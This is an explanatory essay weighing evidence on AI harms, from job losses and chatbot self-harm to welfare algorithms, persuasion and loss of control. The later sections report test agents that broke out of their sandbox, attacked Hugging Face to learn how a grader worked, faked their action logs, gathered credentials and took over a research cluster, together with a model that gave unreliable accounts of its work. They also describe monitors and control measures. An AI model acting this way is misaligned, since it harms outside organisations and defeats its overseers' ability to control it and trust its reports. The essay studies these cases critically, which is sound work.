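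Controls on explosive precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can use to make bombs, vary by country. The EU bars the public from buying some of these chemicals without a licence and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. The United States has no equivalent national system, and in July 2023 Congress let its main programme for securing dangerous chemicals at industrial sites expire. Shops and chemical companies would pay for most of the checks, while taxpayers would fund the licensing and inspections.

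Software repair is getting faster, but probably not fast enough. Models such as Astra can help defenders find flaws, but someone still has to write the fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Large technology companies can afford to do this, while volunteers maintain much of the free software everyone else relies on. A hospital may also have to replace a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates it. AI developers could reasonably pay part of the cost, since their models also help attackers find the flaws.

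Banks can delay unusual payments, check that an account belongs to the person named and warn customers about common scams. How hard they try to prevent scams depends partly on who bears the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. American law mainly protects people against transfers they didn't authorise, so someone persuaded to send the money usually bears the loss, and the bank has less reason to spend money on prevention.

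Taxpayer-funded police can stop an attacker no matter which model the attacker used. Policing works best against crimes that require someone to buy materials or visit a target, because both leave evidence nearby. It is much weaker against online fraud, where the victim may live in Ohio and the scammer in Cambodia. A loss of a few thousand dollars seldom justifies an international investigation.

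## What social and economic harm is AI already doing?

Unlike fraud and sexual deepfakes, some of the harms that people attribute to AI involve no criminal and can come from people using a product as its maker intended. For example, an employer hires fewer graduates, or a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot all night. The evidence that AI causes such harms is strong for some automated decisions and for persuasion in experiments, moderate for the loss of beginners' jobs in a few occupations, and weak for suicides and election results.

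### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up, then compared workers of the same age across these groups.

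Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose about 10 percent. The shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

so young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace. This doesn't mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared. About half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent.

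Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6 percent. Firms hired fewer young workers but didn't dismiss them any faster than before. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude, and it held steady or grew where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and its size depends on what else they adjust for. For workers aged 22 to 25, they compared employment growth in the most exposed group of occupations with growth in the least exposed:

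| Adjusted for | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Neither of the last two figures is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Adjusting for education halves the difference, but it may also hide a real effect. Language models are good at textbook knowledge, so AI may be replacing graduates because of what their degrees taught them. If graduates are instead struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

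Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree most on education, health and public administration. So the 19 percent figure probably exaggerates the gap for the country as a whole.

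Government employment records support the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker, found that in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

### The case for blaming remote work

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach remotely, so employers whose staff work from home have a reason to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the occupations best suited to remote work are largely those exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

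This overlap can mislead any study that looks at AI alone. Let $a$ and $b$ be the true effects of AI and remote work on the share of new hires who are juniors, and $\rho$ the correlation between exposure to the two. If both exposures are on the same scale, a study that leaves out remote work will attribute to AI an effect of roughly

$$\hat{a} = a + \rho b$$

If remote work cut the junior share by 5 percentage points and AI had no effect, AI would still seem to have cut it by almost 4 points.

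Lambert and Schindler examined how exposure to AI and to remote work predicted junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analysed the two separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either exposure predicted a fall of around 5 points in the junior share by 2025. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

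The timing supports their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. But part of that early decline was the end of a pandemic boom in occupations exposed to AI. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, those occupations had returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, and young people's employment in them then fell about 17 points further.

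Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They found a similar gap among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work can't easily explain that gap. The two teams use different data and define juniors differently (one by age, the other by the seniority of the role), so neither result refutes the other. Remote work and AI may also act together, as Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split office jobs into routine tasks that AI could then take over.

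### What the latest figures add

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought workplace use of AI might be widespread enough to cause one. Using the government's monthly household survey, they compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with those of previous summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no spike. The unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, but that broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

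This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so an effect that had been building since 2023 would be part of their baseline.

In November, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but weren't leaving their jobs any faster, which fits the payroll evidence on hiring. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. Something besides AI must be hurting young workers in general.

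Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to employers' growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*. If they are right, some young people are losing out to applicants with better training rather than being replaced by AI.

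Figures from other countries show a similar pattern. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that South Korea had 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, and that industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94 percent of the fall. Those industries added 173,000 workers in their fifties over the same period. But South Korea's young population is shrinking and its older population is growing, which would produce part of this shift without AI. Goldman Sachs found that employment in American call centres was 39 percent below its earlier trend, but cautioned that exposure to AI doesn't prove AI was the only cause.

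However, NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. Fast-growing firms have more money for both software and new staff, though, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

There is no sign yet of mass layoffs. New American claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 a week in late November, the lowest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday probably lowered the count a little. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) also reports that Procter & Gamble and Allstate had, at least by implication, linked large job cuts to AI. Until then, the companies that blamed AI had mostly been in technology. Such statements are weak evidence,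 because investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it hired too many people.

AI has probably reduced openings for beginners in some occupations, such as software development and customer service, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for most youth unemployment.

### Pay and profits

The evidence on pay is even more mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online freelancing platform, which found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Freelancers' pay can fall sooner than employees' pay because freelancers negotiate each job separately, while employers rarely cut existing employees' salaries.

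Among employees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Their data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the highly paid occupations that AI affects. Lambert and Schindler summarise another American study, which found that average wages fell by 4.5 percent in exposed firms and starting pay for juniors by 6.3 percent. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI.

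AI could widen the pay gap between generations even if average pay rises. Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that real hourly earnings in occupations more exposed to AI rose by about 3 percent for workers aged 30 to 49, with no detectable rise for those under 30.

Wage data also exclude shareholders' gains. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made a profit of \$4.4 billion in the year to January 2023 and \$72.9 billion in the year to January 2025. This increase is plainly due to AI. It is harder to show that AI has concentrated the wider technology market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63 percent of the world cloud computing market in mid-2025, by Synergy Research Group's estimate, down from about 66 percent in late 2022.

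Some of the costs fall on people who may never use AI. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would more than double their use by 2030. Local effects can be much larger. PJM runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, D.C., and pays power stations in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor calculated that demand from data centres added \$9.3 billion to these payments for 2025–26, or about \$140 for each of the roughly 67 million people the grid serves.

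### Chatbots, reliance and self-harm

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that another 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

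These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but they don't show how many of them it has made worse. About 5 percent of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. A chatbot might harm some of them and persuade others to get help, and the totals would look the same.

Families have sued AI companies over teenagers' suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbot characters. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and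 gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that he was suicidal before he used ChatGPT and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Transcripts can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but to find that the answer caused a death, a court would also have to decide what the person would have done without it. The evidence that guardrails failed some vulnerable users is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many deaths those failures caused.

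Controlled studies can measure milder effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

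A chatbot designed for treatment can help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested one called Therabot in a randomised trial with 210 adults. The symptoms of users with depression fell by 51 percent on average, significantly more than in a waiting-list control group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that few commercial companions offer.

### Unfair decisions about welfare

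The evidence linking harm to AI is much stronger when an organisation uses a model to decide whom to investigate or reject, because auditors can compare decisions across groups. Amsterdam's Smart Check is one of the best-documented recent cases because the city gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw access to the system and its results. They published their findings in June 2025.

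Smart Check scored welfare applications for signs of error or fraud and sent suspicious ones to investigators. The city had trained it on past investigations and left out nationality and similar details. In testing, it still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, probably because other details in the data indirectly indicated their background. The developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the difference shrank.

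Amsterdam then tried the model on real applicants in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and there was little sign that it chose cases better than human caseworkers. The city abandoned it. A wrong flag in this pilot meant an unpleasant but limited harm, an unnecessary investigation. Without the checks, the city might have used the model on everyone who applied. The case also shows that removing a bias in testing doesn't guarantee fair results once the mix of applicants changes.

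### Persuasion and elections

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can change people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds without acting any differently.

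Persuasive answers can also be less accurate. An earlier study of nearly 77,000 British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Nobody has shown a comparable effect on an election result. The Alan Turing Institute studied the 2024 elections in Britain, the European Union and the United States and found no evidence that AI-generated content had changed their outcomes. Volunteers in an experiment agree to talk to a chatbot, but most voters ignore political messages if they can.

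An effect could still be real but too small for opinion polls to detect. Suppose 5 percent of voters have a long conversation with a partisan chatbot and one in 25 of them switches sides. That would move 0.2 percent of all votes and change the margin between two candidates by 0.4 points, which would decide only a very close race.

### Which of these harms could a guardrail prevent?

Developers can train a model to respond better to someone who is suicidal. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI designed and graded this test itself, and had admitted two months earlier that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Outside testers should include conversations that last for days, because users who are attached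 to a chatbot are likely to have them.

Emotional reliance is harder to prevent, because the warmth and constant availability that make a companion app appealing can also make people depend on it. A developer could add breaks, check users' ages and stop characters from begging people to stay, but it would then lose some of the revenue from its heaviest users, which gives it a reason to do less than it could.

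For persuasion, a guardrail could stop a model from inventing facts or running a network of fake voters. It shouldn't stop the model from making an accurate and convincing argument, which is a legitimate request. Refusal training would not have helped with Smart Check, because nobody made a harmful request. The useful protections there were a comparison of error rates between groups, repeated after launch, and the city government's willingness to abandon the model.

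No guardrail can prevent job losses without making the product less useful. When a firm asks a model to write the market summary that a junior analyst used to write, the request is harmless and the firm has paid for a good answer. If the model refused, the analyst would keep the job only until the firm found another model. Concentrated profits and high electricity use also come from customers buying a service that works. Governments have better tools for these harms, such as subsidies for training beginners, competition law, taxes on profits and rules that make data centres pay for the power stations and lines they need.

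## How strong is the case that AI could escape human control?

The harms in the previous section mostly come from AI systems doing what people ask. Loss of control is a different problem, and there is no known case of it in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The case for worrying is therefore an argument, with five premises:

1. AI systems become able to pursue long, complicated tasks on their own.
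2. Training doesn't reliably give them the goals their developers intended.
3. For many goals, a system does better if it keeps resources and avoids correction.
4. Competition leads people to deploy such systems anyway.
5. People could then fail to regain control.

The best-known defenders of this case include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Narayanan and Kapoor in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides relied mainly on theory and laboratory tests until 2026, when AI agents began breaking into real organisations' computers.

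### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using versions with weaker safeguards than its products have. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible.

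The agents used a shared store of software packages to access the internet and contact each other, though they had permission to do neither. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, attributes about 5 percent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

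Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the grader would also check how they got the flag. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader didn't check how the agents got the flag, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

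Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a simpler motive from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that the agents stole information to do well in an exam. METR's account is probably closer to the truth, because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Those transcripts don't show that the agents felt anything. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, criticised the "anthropomorphic framing" of popular accounts, one of which described the agents as successive civilisations.

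The investigation also had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact unpublished information. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. Platformer quotes them admitting they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

### Misconfigured tests and a shelved model

Anthropic, Meta and Google models also got into real systems during tests, but for a different reason. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the companies blamed test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Meta's model changed another company's internal systems. Hindustan Times lists four cases at Anthropic. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos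 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

These breaches are weaker evidence of unintended goals than the OpenAI breaches, because testers had told the models to attack something and had set up the boundary wrongly. They are still good evidence that a testing mistake can now harm outsiders. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its own agents may have affected. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the later cases critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

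In September, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult jobs, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. OpenAI kept the base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

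### Can AI systems pursue long tasks?

LeCun has long argued that language models can't, because they produce their output piece by piece and errors accumulate. If each step has a chance $e$ of a mistake that the system never repairs, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

A system with a 1 percent error rate per step would complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time.

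The formula is correct, but agents have become much better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy exercise in all 12 attempts, typically after 15 hours of work. In July, an OpenAI agent passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger computing budget, and the newer one then coordinated hundreds of others for days. So this premise is already largely true for work on computers. LeCun also doubts that language models understand the physical world well enough to act in it, and that objection is harder to dismiss. An AI system that couldn't keep a power station running would still depend on people.

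### Does training produce the intended goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Humans later invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. They argue that training also selects for behaviour, and that a developer can't choose which inner goals produce it.

OpenAI found something similar on a small scale. During a training run that contributed to the July model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI thinks the agents' secret communication grew out of other training that let agents work together. In November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects this behaviour was a side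 effect of training models to resist prompt injection.

More capable models haven't always been better at staying within their instructions. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning and took it anyway. But AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

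In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus takes some comfort from the fact that the July system was only trying to cheat on a test and hadn't invented its own goal. Developers might fix such cheating with better rewards and controls. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Some of the July agents also refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

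Even after a hundredfold improvement, some agents could still break out, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. If one in ten would otherwise have broken out, one in a thousand still would, or 20 out of 20,000. In July, a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others. The evidence that training is unreliable is therefore strong. There is much less evidence that training produces a goal that lasts from one task to the next, as most takeover scenarios require.

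### Would a system seek resources and avoid correction?

Hinton argues that a system able to set its own subgoals will discover that gaining more control helps with almost any task. Bengio worries particularly about self-preservation, since a system can't finish a task after someone switches it off. LeCun replies that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. He may be right about the drive, but Hinton's argument applies even without one, as long as extra access would make the system's task easier.

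Some of the July agents did behave this way, abandoning their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small in scale. However, the tampering targeted the automated grader, and METR saw no reasoning about deceiving people. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

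Whether breaking the rules helps a system depends on its task. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $s$ within its limits and $b$ if it breaks them, and has a chance $c$ of being stopped when it does. An agent that cares only about success does better by breaking the limits if

$$(1-c)\,b > s$$

If a task is impossible within the limits, $s$ is zero, and the agent gains from breaking them if it has almost any chance of getting away with it. If the agent would succeed 90 percent of the time within the limits and 95 percent of the time by breaking them, it gains only if the chance of being stopped is below about 5 percent. This fits what happened in July, when 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their main message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved.

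The premise also fits an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language article, reports that agents were given an impossible task and repeatedly ordered never to give up. About 40 of them then probed Epoch AI's live website for confidential data. So the premise seems true of some tasks, but not of nearly every goal. Developers can also make it less often true by rewarding agents that report a task as impossible, as OpenAI now does.

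### Would people deploy such systems anyway?

Competition has already led Anthropic and OpenAI to weaken their promises about dangerous models. Companies say they will use more of their AI systems' work for safety when progress becomes very fast, but the podcast host Robert Wiblin notes that none has committed to a specific share. He thinks the competitive pressure at that point "could be irresistible".

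Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to be more careful. They argue that businesses adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are expensive, and that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and American banks' response to the July attack both support them. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks then restricted which systems their agents could access and how long the agents could run. But all the major banks still use agents.

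This reply also doesn't account for the July attack. Nobody had trusted the agents with access to Hugging Face. They broke in from a test environment, and customers never had the chance to reject the main model. A company can therefore create the risk just by developing and testing a powerful system, however cautious its customers are.

Some critics accept this but consider it an ordinary failure of security and management. The security company Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, titled its commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). A "normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex, closely connected systems make almost inevitable. Both readings are compatible with the premise, because competition tends to make companies spend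 less time on management and security.

### Could people fail to regain control?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will have to get safety right on the first attempt, because a system powerful enough to defeat them would leave them no chance to learn from failure. Their critics expect gradual progress, with smaller failures that give people time to react.

Smaller failures did occur in 2026, but OpenAI reacted slowly to them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the agents built another within days. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

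In September another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes this time, but that OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. Exercises run in 2025 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had pointed to the same problem. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* concludes that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do.

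Still, people regained control every time. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the July agents earned no money, held no funds and bought no computing power, so someone else owned every machine they used. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR had similarly judged that the agents inside four leading companies in early 2026 could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but couldn't make it withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

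Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people and institutions let it do. They also expect defenders to have their own AI, and they predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers, which counts against the prediction about persuasion. But persuading people to donate falls far short of persuading thousands of engineers to leave a dangerous system running.

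This is the weakest of the five premises. To escape human control permanently, a system would have to keep running on machines that people couldn't find or switch off, and keep paying for or stealing the electricity and parts it needed. ITWeb argues that an agent could already earn money, hold it and buy computing power. Doing all of this for years while governments and companies tried to stop it would be far harder.

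Whether the July attack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. A UN scientific panel uses the term for situations where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard, Russell has good grounds to say that OpenAI lost control of part of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI did not lose control by Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, because it regained control within days of noticing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra, who felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This was her impression of how far events had gone, not an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

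### How likely, and how soon?

One way to estimate the risk is to assign a probability to each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), using six premises similar to the five above. His estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 was

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

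He later raised the total to more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of calculation because people tend to give each stage a moderate probability, and multiplying several moderate probabilities always gives a small total. Six stages at 80 percent each give 26 percent, while six at 95 percent give 74 percent, so modest disagreements about each stage can produce a large disagreement about the total.

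Surveys have asked for the total directly. Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions:

| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
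| AI researchers | Will human inability to control AI cause that outcome? | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |

The researchers' answers can't all be taken literally. Inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the inconsistency, but the wording probably affected the answers too. Answers also varied widely. The average answer about control was 19 percent, nearly twice the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

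Estimates of timing are just as sensitive to wording. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found a year before. When asked about automating every *occupation*, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. In late 2025, experts on another Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 at 23 percent on average. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. This is a forecast of AI's abilities and not a direct estimate of whether people could control it.

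All of these estimates predate the July attack, and individuals have since given higher ones. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Hindustan Times. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The career-advice organisation has considered this the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so its view isn't a new response to the evidence.

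Nobody can check these figures against a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because they can count how many of millions of houses have burned, but no society has ever built machines more capable than its people. Smaller incidents are easier to count, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain recorded 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, a new peak. But publicity about Hugging Face may have led people to report more of them, and nobody knows what share of small incidents would grow into a catastrophe.

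We would learn little about which forecasters are right by waiting a decade. If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, spread evenly over the years, and another puts it at almost zero, ten quiet years should lower our odds that the first is right by only about 3 percent. Short-term accuracy is also little help in choosing between them, because in the tournament, people who forecast short-term events more accurately didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk. The surveys are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they are a poor guide to how large it is.

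### Protection from users and protection from the model

Guardrails against misuse assume that the user is the adversary and the model is on the developer's side. In July, the only user was OpenAI, and it had made a legitimate request. Most of the usual protections would have had nothing to act on:

| Guardrail | How it stops a malicious user | Why it gives little protection from the model |
|---|---|---|
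| Refusal training | The model declines a harmful request | The request may be harmless, and the model itself makes the decision |
| Input classifier | It blocks a harmful prompt | The prompt may contain nothing harmful |
| Account ban | The developer removes the user | The user has done nothing wrong |
| Vetted access | The developer admits only trusted people | The model works with a trusted person's permissions |

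Developers have to design protections against the model itself so that they would work even if the model were trying to defeat them. Redwood Research calls this approach "AI control". Developers can isolate the model from the internet, give it only the passwords it needs, check each action before it takes effect and keep the ability to stop it.

Some technology can help prevent both misuse and loss of control if developers apply it to what the model does as well as what users ask. OpenAI found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. It also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Neither system was running on those tests. The company now requires such monitoring when its most capable models use tools in training or evaluation, and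 Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes.

OpenAI tested the monitors on an attack it had already studied and had improved them using what it learned, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar attack. The monitors also depend on models continuing to write down what they are doing. The July agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but didn't try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the grader wouldn't read it.

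## Which harms should have priority?

A government with \$100 million to spend on reducing harm from AI could hire auditors to find unfair automated decisions, or it could fund research on keeping powerful systems under control. People disagree about which should come first partly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and more evidence could narrow that disagreement. They also disagree about what a society owes to people it is already harming and to people who may never exist, which no forecast can settle.

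### The expected-value argument

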